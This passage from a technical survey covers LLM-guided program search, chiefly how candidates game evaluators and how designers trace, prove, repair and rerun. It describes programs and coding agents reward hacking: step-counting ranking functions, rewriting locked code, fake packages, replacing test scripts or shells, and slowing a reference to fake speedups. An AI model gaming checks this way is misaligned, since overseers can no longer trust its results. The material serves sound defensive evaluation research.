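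Reading the code can become another form of selection. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a run in which the researchers rejected the top program, from iteration 1264, because it had rewritten locked code, and reported the program from iteration 1073 instead. The rejection was justified, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from a single run whether the earlier program is a repeatable result or came from a lucky lineage.

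## Tracing, intervention and proof

After reading a program and forming a theory about how it earns its score, people can run the program to test that theory. Tracing records the values that the program reads and calculates as it runs. For example, counting the tokens that a cache rule keeps exposes a rule that discards nothing. An intervention changes only one input or one part of the code. A proof establishes that a stated property holds for every input. These methods take more work than running a test, so they suit a few leading candidates better than a whole population.

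### A ranking function that counts steps

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry concerning singularities, which are points where a shape is not smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove singularities by repeated blow-ups. A blow-up replaces the point with all the directions through it, which can separate the crossing branches.

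To prove that this process ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, which gives each singularity a rank that falls as the process continues. If the ranks are non-negative whole numbers, they cannot fall forever. Hironaka solved the problem in 1964 for characteristic zero, which includes the ordinary numbers. It remains open in dimension four and above in positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself p times gives 0 for some prime p.

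Bérczi built a simplified simulator, which he later restricted to dimension four and p = 3. It stores a polynomial as a list of exponents, chooses each blow-up by a fixed rule, and computes 26 numerical features from the current state. A candidate turns these features into a rank. Most ranks have several components, which the evaluator compares in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary.

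The best rank so far must improve at least once in every five steps until the polynomial reaches a simple form called the monomial phase. The evaluator follows each test polynomial for up to 30 steps and counts violations of this and several other rules, so a perfect candidate has a count of zero.

In the first few runs, candidates exploited signals that tracked elapsed time, such as the number of exceptional divisors (the pieces that blow-ups add) created so far. Let n be the number of steps taken. The function

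R = −n

falls by 1 at every step, whatever the polynomial looks like. It would fall just as steadily in a process that never ended, so it is useless for proving that the process ends.

Although −n has no lowest value, 31 − n is a positive whole number throughout the 30 steps that the evaluator follows. A candidate that returned 31 − n before the monomial phase and 0 afterwards would have no violations on any polynomial, so held-out tests would not expose it.

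### Changing the count and the geometry separately

A trace of this function gives the ranks 31, 30, 29 and so on for every polynomial. This is suspicious but not conclusive. A genuine ranking function could also fall at every step, because the geometry usually becomes simpler as the count rises.

Two interventions separate these explanations. The first keeps the polynomial and changes the count from 3 to 10. The geometry is the same, but the rank drops from 28 to 21. The second keeps the count at 3 and substitutes a much more complicated polynomial, and the rank stays at 28. If the function depended only on the geometry, the rank would stay the same in the first case and change in the second.

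Bérczi's evaluator also runs each candidate twice on the same features and requires the same rank both times. This can catch a candidate that keeps its own counter, because the counter will have changed by the second call. The check misses a candidate that computes 31 − n, because both calls receive the same n. To prevent that, the designer has to remove the count from the features.

He also plotted the ranks for a reference polynomial, and logged violations and the lengths of any unchanged stretches. These records helped him notice when a perfect score came from a weak test set or a scoring fault.

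### When history is part of the problem

Removing all history would be too strict, because many established algorithms for resolving singularities use a record of earlier blow-ups. Bérczi's simulator keeps a simple version of this record, called the boundary, which stores one whole number for each variable. He accepts ranking functions that use the boundary because it belongs to the current state, and he credits boundary features with helping the search overcome long stretches without progress.

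However, the boundary can also act as a step counter. For the test polynomial z³ + x¹² + w⁶, each of the first two steps lowers the exponent of x by 3 and adds 3 to the boundary. The table shows the ranks at these steps under the second of his three published ranking functions, calculated from the formulas in the paper. Lower ranks are better. In the last row, the process starts from the polynomial it had reached after two steps, so the boundary is empty.

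| State | Boundary total | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Start: z³ + x¹² + w⁶ | 0 | (3, 4280, 531, 4701, 200) |
| After one step: z³ + x⁹ + w⁶ | 3 | (3, 4280, 531, 4687, 200) |
| After two steps: z³ + x⁶ + w⁶ | 6 | (3, 4130, 522, 4675, 200) |
| Fresh start: z³ + x⁶ + w⁶ | 0 | (3, 4230, 522, 4701, 200) |

In the first step, only the fourth component falls, and only because the boundary total rises. The last two rows have the same polynomial but different histories, so comparing them amounts to an intervention on history. The two earlier steps lower the second and fourth components. The two rows with an empty boundary have different ranks, so the function also depends on the polynomial, unlike 31 − n.

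Bérczi's list of features describes the boundary total as a way to discourage the process from building up the boundary without progress. That description alone would have misled a reader, because in all three published functions a larger total lowers the rank, and a lower rank counts as progress.

Bérczi allows functions to use the boundary, so that alone does not make these functions exploits. The boundary total is at first an unreliable clock, because when the simulator moves on from x to w, it erases the entry for x and the total drops back to 3.

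After six steps, however, only z³ is left. By the simulator's published rules, each further step returns z³ unchanged and adds 3 to the boundary entry for z. The rank keeps improving up to the 30-step limit, although the polynomial never reaches the monomial phase. After step six, the function only counts steps, as −n does.

### The counterexample

The function in the table had no violations on a benchmark of 71 cases. These contain only 47 different polynomials. The other cases repeat one of the 47, mostly with the terms in a different order. Bérczi then used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a polynomial outside the benchmark on which the function fails:

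z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰.

A trace shows the cause of the failure. After four steps, the rank is (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220), and none of the next five ranks is lower. At step 9, the rank is (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210). The last three components have fallen, but the second has risen from 915 to 999 and decides the comparison.

An earlier function had a related weakness when he rewrote it as a list of components. On another polynomial, its second component fell to zero, the lowest possible value, after two steps. No later rank with a positive second component could then be an improvement, however much the remaining components improved. The best rank stayed the same for more than ten steps.

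Bérczi added the first of these polynomials and 28 other difficult cases to the benchmark, which brought it to 100 cases. One of the new cases has an exponent of 100. He restarted the search from the function that had failed, and after about four hours AlphaEvolve found a new function with no violations on the 100 cases.

The search used all 100 cases, so the function's success on them is not an independent test. Bérczi conjectures that the function works more generally, based on only finite evidence. The previous function also had no known exceptions until someone looked for one and found it.

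### What removing a component can miss

A common intervention on code is to delete one part and see whether the score drops. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the part did nothing, because the test may be too short to show its effect. In the first step of the table, the rank fell only because of the boundary total. Without it, the rank would have stayed level for one step, which the five-step rule allows. Deleting the total would add violations only later, once only z³ remains, because no other feature changes from then on and the rank would stay constant.

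Redundant code causes a similar problem. Suppose a packing program enlarges its circles in two places, each time until they only just pass the overlap test. Deleting either piece of code leaves the score unchanged because the other still enlarges the circles. Measuring how much the program gained from the test's tolerance requires deleting both. Likewise, Bérczi's function receives boundary data through several features, so removing the total would not remove its dependence on history.

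If a program has few possible inputs, an auditor can avoid this problem by trying them all. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did this for rules that allow or block requests from AI agents. Their experiments trained small language models with reinforcement learning and did not involve LLM-guided program search, but the method of finding causes also applies to programs. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, whose values can be combined in 124,416 ways. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient.

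Suppose the rules block a request if the user is untrusted or the message contains a password, and one request meets both conditions. Changing either feature alone leaves the request blocked, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. Checking every combination reveals two minimal reasons for the block, each a single feature.

Requiring only sufficiency would create a new loophole, because a list of all ten features is always sufficient. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded a model for citing sufficient features, it learned to cite too many, in one case eight when three determined the decision. The reward measure ended at 0.940, while an exact measure of the explanations' accuracy fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A reward for correct decisions alone was no better at judging explanations, and ranked the worse of two explanations higher about half the time.

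Interactions between parts of a program make it hard to assign credit even when no code is redundant. *EvoPINN* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM-guided search to design neural networks that solve equations from physics. Each candidate has a network design and a training procedure. The search changes only one of these in each round and gives every candidate in that round the same training budget and random seed, which makes it easier to attribute an improvement to the part that changed. But Yin and colleagues note that accepting a change to one part changes what works well for the other.

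Suppose the original error is 10, changing either the design or the training procedure alone reduces it to 9, and changing both reduces it to 4. The new design appears to remove 1 point of error if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so neither figure is the design's contribution independent of the training procedure.

An intervention can also create an input that the program would never receive. One of Bérczi's features counts the variables with a nonzero boundary entry, and another adds up the entries. Raising the total from 0 to 3 while leaving the count at 0 produces a combination that no boundary can have. The function still returns a rank, but that rank is poor evidence of how the function behaves on real boundaries.

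Changing the boundary itself and recomputing every feature is better. The simulator may still be unable to reach the new state, since it never keeps entries for more than two variables at once. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because the simulator reaches both states.

### From a construction to a proof

Traces and interventions apply to particular runs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) explains that tests check a finite set of executions, whereas formal verification proves that a program meets a mathematical specification. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) points out that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve score programs with tests, so their scores establish no formal properties of the surviving programs.

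Trying to prove that the blow-up process ends would reveal the flaw in 31 − n, which reaches 0 at step 31 even if the process has not finished, and is negative after that. Bérczi's first successful function would not be enough for a proof either, because its ranks can be fractions, which can fall forever without reaching zero (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). He therefore had the next search round each component to a whole number.

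Rounding rules out such fractions but does not make a proof possible. For z³ + x¹² + w⁶, the simulated process never reaches the monomial phase, so no ranking function can prove that it does. Thirty steps are too few to show this, but a much longer run would, because the fourth component depends on the logarithm of the boundary total and falls more and more slowly. After roughly 500 steps, it begins to go five steps at a time without improving.

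Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to construct finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. When a construction worked well for many primes, they asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula for its size and a proof. They then compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. In one case, they used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step.

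The three-dimensional construction is small enough to count by hand when p = 5. The formula gives

5³/4 + 7 × 5²/8 − 1/8 = 53.

The set itself has nine points in each of the four slices where the first coordinate is not zero and 17 in the remaining slice, which also makes 53. The comparison tests only the size. The proof must also show that the set contains a line in every direction, and it must cover every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

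Agreement at a few primes is weak evidence for a formula fitted to those primes, because a cubic can be found to match any four sizes. Deep Think derived its formula from the construction, so a match was better evidence that the derivation was sound. The proof needed long but fairly elementary counting, which AlphaProof could handle.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, whose number of points varies irregularly from prime to prime. There was no exact formula for the size of the set, only the estimate

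p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)).

The last term means that the error is at most some constant times p^(3/2). Because the constant is unspecified, no single computed size can contradict the estimate. A plot of the error over many primes might have raised or lowered confidence in the estimate, but it could not have proved it.

The argument was also too difficult for AlphaProof, which needed every step to rest on results already in mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The mathematicians therefore checked the four-dimensional proof by hand, as they did a five-dimensional construction. Language models can help with such checks, but *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) cautions that even panels of LLM reviewers cannot guarantee that a proof in ordinary language is correct.

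Formal proofs have since become much longer, so length alone is less of an obstacle than it was for AlphaProof in 2025. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a Lean proof of about 650,000 lines for a different Kakeya problem, in ordinary three-dimensional space. Contributors wrote and reviewed the definitions and theorem statements, while AI agents worked on the proofs.

A proof may also cover a different construction from the one the search found. For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve proposed complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the idea and found a better construction, which Terence Tao detailed in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025). In three dimensions, his set leaves out about 2.44q² log q of the q³ points, compared with 2q² log q for a simple random construction. People wrote the final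 proofs, which apply to Tao's construction, not AlphaEvolve's original program.

### What a proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement describes the intended task. Suppose a theorem about a scheduling program states only that the transactions in its schedule never conflict. An empty schedule satisfies this condition, so the theorem can hold for a program that leaves out every transaction. The proof would be valid, and an evaluator that relied on it would wrongly accept the program for every input.

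A specification can also be slightly out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues removed one rule at a time from an access policy and compared the decisions over all 124,416 combinations. Removing the most influential rule changed 10.1% of the decisions, or about 12,600 cases, and removing the least influential one changed 2.3%. A program could be proved to follow the incomplete policy and still be wrong in every case where the decision changed.

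*Numina Fuse* mentions a script that confirms the main theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out an extra assumption added as an axiom, but not a definition that means something other than its author intended, so people still have to read the definitions.

A proof that a program's output is correct doesn't show how fast the program runs. A provably correct GPU kernel could still do work that the timer doesn't measure. Speed needs a separate proof. In *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), language models propose, formalise and prove bounds on the running time of evolutionary algorithms. Such bounds normally count steps, so they would not establish how many milliseconds a kernel takes on a particular chip.

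Proving that a result is correct may not show how the program produced it. An exact proof that 26 circles fit in a square holds whether the program returned a stored list or computed the arrangement with a new algorithm.

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, report carefully what their proofs leave out. A mimetic operator is a table of coefficients for approximating derivatives on a grid while preserving laws such as conservation. In their search, the language model proposes only the structure, for example how many grid points each row may use. Ordinary code then calculates the coefficients, and a separate verifier tests the result.

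For four of the best operators, the decimal coefficients were replaced with exact fractions and every equation was checked again. This avoids the packing task's tolerance problem, because each equation either holds exactly or fails. In the strongest operator, the replacement changed the original solution by at most about 10^−9.

The exact equations have a useful consequence for simulations of heat flow. If u lists the temperatures on the grid, with zeros at both ends, G calculates their gradient, and Q and P are positive definite matrices, then the energy E = ½uᵀQu satisfies

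dE/dt = −(Gu)ᵀP(Gu) ≤ 0.

Positive definite means vᵀPv is above zero for every nonzero v, so the energy can never grow. With the standard operator used for comparison, the energy can temporarily rise by 6.6%.

The standard operator was about 69 times more accurate than the new one on de Curtò and de Zarzà's test problem, and the new one did not allow longer time steps. The results apply only to evenly spaced grids in one dimension. De Curtò and de Zarzà did not finish comparing their operators with known ones, so they don't claim to have discovered a new family.

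The search still made progress under strict verification. The verifier accepted 55% of proposals when the language model was given full results from earlier attempts, compared with 13.3% of random proposals. A simpler search based on expert knowledge reached 50%, so knowledge of where to search may explain much of the language model's advantage over random proposals.

The drawback is a narrower search, because the language model could choose only among structures that the compiler could handle. The search in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* is narrower still and changes only numerical parameters in controllers and certificates of a fixed form. AlphaEvolve can write arbitrary code, which is much harder to cover with a proof prepared in advance.

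Proofs about complete programs are possible, however. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* applies its method to more than thirty algorithms, using a language that combines code with specifications and proofs. The method starts from descriptions in the scientific literature, so it is already clear what each algorithm should do. A program discovered by a search may have no such description. Someone then has to write the specification after seeing the program, and may copy the program's faults into it.

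## Repairing the evaluator and rerunning the search

An exploit reveals a condition missing from the evaluator. The designer has to add that condition and also deal with copies of the exploit, because it has often spread to other programs by the time anyone notices it.

### From an exploit to a test

The designer should first save the exploit's exact code, output and score, along with the test inputs, random seed and evaluator version. The designer should then rerun the exploit from these files to check that it still earns its score. If it does not, it cannot be used to test whether a repair is effective.

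The condition added to the evaluator should state a requirement of the task rather than describe the exploit. For the packing program that enlarges every radius by 0.00005, the condition is that circles must not overlap at all. A test that searches the code for the number 0.00005 would reject this program but accept a child program that uses 0.00004.

The repaired evaluator must reject the saved exploit and accept a known good solution. For example, a 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 is a valid packing, with neighbouring centres at coordinates such as 0.1 and 0.3. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998, which is less than the required 0.2, so a check with no tolerance finds an overlap and rejects the grid. Running the grid through the evaluator exposes this mistake, and the designer can fix it by having the evaluator read the printed decimals as exact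 fractions.

### Rescoring the population

Scores from the old and new evaluators are not comparable, so the designer has to rescore the stored programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited 600 finished runs of three search systems on five tasks. For the task of ordering 300 transactions, they reran programs and counted the transactions in each schedule.

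To save time, they went through each run in order and reran a program only if its recorded score beat the best program that had passed so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200, or roughly 720 instead of 24,000 for the 120 runs on this task.

The shortcut works when the repair only rejects programs. If the repair also changes the scores of valid programs, a program with a low old score may have the highest new one, so the designer has to rescore every program. The shortcut also leaves most programs unchecked, so the designer does not know which of them are safe to use as parents.

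Before the audit, the best program from AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as the best of a set of programs written independently, without search, using the same number of tokens. After the audit, the ratio was 1.02.

Rescoring corrects the reported result but cannot recover the proposals that the search wasted on the exploit. In three runs, programs using the exploit filled the entire upper part of the archive, and Oved and colleagues dropped those runs from the comparison.

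### Why deleting the winner is not enough

In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so deleting the winner would have promoted another program that used it. More than a third of all candidates received the score that this exploit produced.

Parent-child records help to find the copies, but not those that the model took from another program in its prompt. Tracing those requires the database to record every program in each prompt.

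A program descended from one that used the exploit may no longer use it and may contain useful work. It therefore makes sense to remove the programs that fail the new test and quarantine their relatives until someone has checked them. A quarantined program stays in the database but cannot become a parent or appear in a prompt.

Some effects of an exploit remain after every copy has been removed. *EvoRank* (2026) describes a search that gives more iterations to islands that have improved recently, so an exploit's jump in score can make its island look promising. Written notes on past attempts may also describe the exploit. The designer should reset the islands' improvement statistics and remove such notes.

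The cleanest rerun starts from the original seed program with an empty database. Starting from a population saved before the exploit appeared takes less computing power, but the designer must rescore that population first. A restart can also keep an old weakness. For example, Bérczi's restart kept the boundary total that can count steps.

### Exclusion or a lower score

Ishibashi and colleagues keep flagged programs out of the parent pool. A designer could instead lower their scores, but subtracting a fixed penalty may achieve nothing when the score has no upper limit. A flagged program that scores 10^10 would still outscore every valid packing after a penalty of 1,000. Replacing the score with a low one is safer, but the program may remain eligible as a parent.

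*Frontis-MA1* shows how this could happen. Its evolutionary search chooses programs with positive rewards as parents for improvement and the others as parents for debugging. Its separate reinforcement-learning stage gives exploits a penalty of −0.5. If the search stored an exploit with that penalty, the model could receive it as a program to debug. The model might then produce a good program, if removing one line is enough, or a version of the exploit that the check no longer detects.

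Penalties make more sense in reinforcement learning, where a low reward changes the model's weights and makes the exploit less likely. In a standard program search the weights stay fixed, so the model can learn from a penalised program only if that program appears in a later prompt. Exclusion therefore loses little information. Its main drawback is that false alarms exclude legitimate programs, but quarantine lets the designer restore them.

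### The hacker–fixer loop

Fixing one exploit often leaves others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the cycle of attack and repair. It is a benchmark study of single coding agents, but the designer of a program search can attack and repair an evaluator in the same way.

Three strong models were first told to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. They could not read the tests, but they found exploits for 323 tasks (16%). This figure measures how many tasks permit cheating, not how often agents cheat without such instructions. A language model separated the exploits from honest solutions, and a manual check of 49 hackable tasks found no false alarms.

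One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process, or replacing the command that lists the resolutions. A test that blocks only one of these exploits still accepts the other two.

The loop uses three agents. A hacker tries to pass the evaluator without solving the task and gets up to three attempts per round. A fixer studies the successful exploit and edits the evaluator. A solver then attempts the task as intended, and the loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes. Otherwise, the fixer tries again with a record of the failure. The loop stops when the hacker fails or after ten attack rounds. In the full version, the hacker can read the evaluator, and fixers can share general repairs between tasks.

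All the agents in the loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, except on KernelBench, where a fixed reference solution served as the solver. Zhong and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired evaluators without being able to read them. In some attacks, they gave the model a description of a known exploit as a hint.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: successful attacks with a hint | 62% | 0% |
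| KernelBench: successful attacks without a hint | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: successful attacks with a hint | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: successful attacks without a hint | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results required an extra repair after the loop had finished, because the loop's final evaluator stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The fixers had blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels along with the exploits, and the reference solution still passed because it never called that function. In the extra repair, a fixer saw one rejected honest solution and relaxed two checks, which restored the acceptance rate for honest solutions to 98%. A known good solution therefore protects against overly strict repairs only if it resembles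 the programs the search will write.

Relaxing a check can let exploits back in. The evaluator from the fifth round had stopped every attack made without a hint, but after the same relaxation it let through 61% of them. The designer should rerun every saved exploit after any change to the evaluator, including one that makes it more lenient.

The final rate of 0% also applies only to attackers who see neither the evaluator nor its verdicts. Zhong and colleagues collected one set of attacking kernels and ran it against each version of the evaluator. But a program search receives a score for every candidate and can adapt. Inside the loop, the hacker could read the evaluator for most of the run and was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds. One exploit slowed down the reference program to get a reported speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts without access to the evaluator used this idea.

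More exploits survived on Terminal Bench. One left a program running in the background to replace the test script as soon as the script appeared, and its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%. Another replaced the shell that runs the tests, and its success rate fell from 78% to 68%. By default, the agent and the tests share a container and have the same permissions, so moving the tests to a separate container seems more promising than adding checks.

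Repairs can make an evaluator weaker. Zhong and colleagues found that when the hacker in the loop could not read the evaluator, the success rate of attacks with a hint rose from 43% to 51% after the repairs, excluding honest solutions. Some tasks cannot be checked by testing the final state. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

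### Why repairs must be executed

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined repairs to tests that reward coding agents during reinforcement learning. The study's method of checking repairs applies to program search, but its rates do not, because it is a study of training. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with known correct patches.

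A supposed exploit can turn out to be a correct solution. When a language model tried to write wrong patches that pass the tests, its patches passed on 14 tasks. On three of these, every passing patch was the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks (22.4%). Adding tests to reject those correct fixes would have made the evaluator worse.

A language model then wrote tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear pass or fail on the correct patch, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. The faults in the tests were often small, such as importing code from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

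Another language model judged whether each test would block the exploit it targeted, and returned 92 yes verdicts across four versions of the repair process. Of these, 61 could be checked by running the code, and 30 of the 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the correct patch, and in the other 16 it accepted both the correct patch and the exploit.

Running each test on the correct patch first removes only the tests that are too strict. Without this check, the judge considered seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. With it, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases, because the tests also accepted the exploit. The designer therefore has to run every new test on both the correct patch and the exploit.

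Even execution can give misleading results if it uses the wrong files. Some of Rajan's repair runs read exploits from a results file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted differed from the confirmed ones. Another script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. Identifying each saved exploit by a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, would expose the first fault, and stopping whenever a patch does not apply in full would prevent the second.

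Automated repairs can work when they are run to determine which ones to keep. In data used to train a coding agent, Rajan identified 324 wrong patches that had passed their tests. For 290 of them, the repair process produced a test that accepted the correct patch and rejected the wrong one. Language models classified the patches as wrong, and no person labelled the cases.

Rajan also tested evaluators by corrupting correct outputs, which requires no language model. On 40 scientific tasks, 780 corrupted outputs revealed five evaluators that accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted undefined values elsewhere. Attacks by language models had not exploited any of the five. The method is easy to apply to circle packing. Enlarging the circles of a tight packing by 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001 shows how small a violation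 the evaluator can detect.

### Replaying a frozen winner

When the rerun ends, the designer should freeze the winning program and test it again without returning the result to the search. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a system that searches for programs and mathematical results.

Before a search, a task contract specifies which code may change, which data the search may use, how the evaluator works, what resources are available, and what researchers could claim from a successful result. The system adds every trial, including failures, to a permanent record. Each proposal must include an observation that would refute it.

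EPOCH treats each check as passed, failed or unresolved, and accepts a candidate only if it passes every required check. If a missing device prevents the evaluator from starting, the result is unresolved. The same rule would have prevented the fault in the jailbreak search, where the evaluator counted missing responses as successes.

The final replay uses data that the search has not seen. If someone improves the program in response to a failure, the new version belongs to a new experiment, and its success does not count as a successful replay of the original.

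A replay also needs a check that is partly independent of the original evaluator, which would accept the slightly enlarged circles again. A second evaluator, written from the problem statement alone, could reject them. For some results, a formal proof provides a further check.

Oved and colleagues found a program that received a false cost on Cloudcast, a task that involves planning data transfers at low cost. The simulator calculated the cost from network data in the program's own answer, and running the program again reproduced the false cost exactly. Only comparing that data with the network supplied by the task revealed the problem.

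### Do EPOCH's rules reduce false discoveries?

The rules are sensible, but the experiments do not show whether following them reduces false discoveries. To test this, researchers would have to run searches with and without the rules, check the accepted results independently, and compare the share of false results in each group.

EPOCH averaged 0.65 on 12 programming tasks, compared with 0.53 for AdaEvolve, the best competing system. In a replay on new inputs for seven tasks, EPOCH led AdaEvolve by 0.04. The two comparisons cover different sets of programs, so the smaller lead does not measure overfitting. The average scores also do not measure how many accepted results were false.

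Guo and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, on six tasks that involve tuning machine-learning models. Without the admission check, the combined score fell from 77.48 to 40.21. But this score gives the best version on each task 100 points and the worst zero, which can magnify tiny differences. On one task, the full system had an accuracy of 0.71 and every reduced version had 0.70.

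The admission check rejected about 35% of proposals, and without it the system rejected none. The check was therefore active, but some of the proposals it rejected may have been correct.

One search gives better evidence that the rules encourage careful claims. It looked for five whole numbers whose weighted sums are all different, with the largest number as small as possible. It found a set whose largest number was 442 and ruled out anything smaller. A second program meant to confirm this ran out of time, so Guo and colleagues list the result as verified by only one method.

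### What to report

To repeat a result, a reader needs the winning program, the exact version of the evaluator, the test inputs and the random seeds. The designer should publish these in full, along with the exploits, the checks that candidates failed and every change to the evaluator. Rajan could not verify the exploits on two tasks from another training set because the run had saved only parts of the files.

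Each candidate gives the search another chance to find a lucky score or an exploit, so the reported number of candidates should include those from discarded runs and from searches before the repair. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting tokens too, because the average number of tokens per candidate ranged from about 16,000 to 39,000, depending on the system and task.

They also suggest storing a measure of how much of the task each candidate completed. A count of scheduled transactions would have made the reruns in the scheduling audit unnecessary, but a similar count would not have exposed the false transfer costs in Cloudcast.

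Anyone who claims to have found no exploits should state which model or person looked for them and how many attempts they made. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits on 22.4% of Rajan's 49 tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs.
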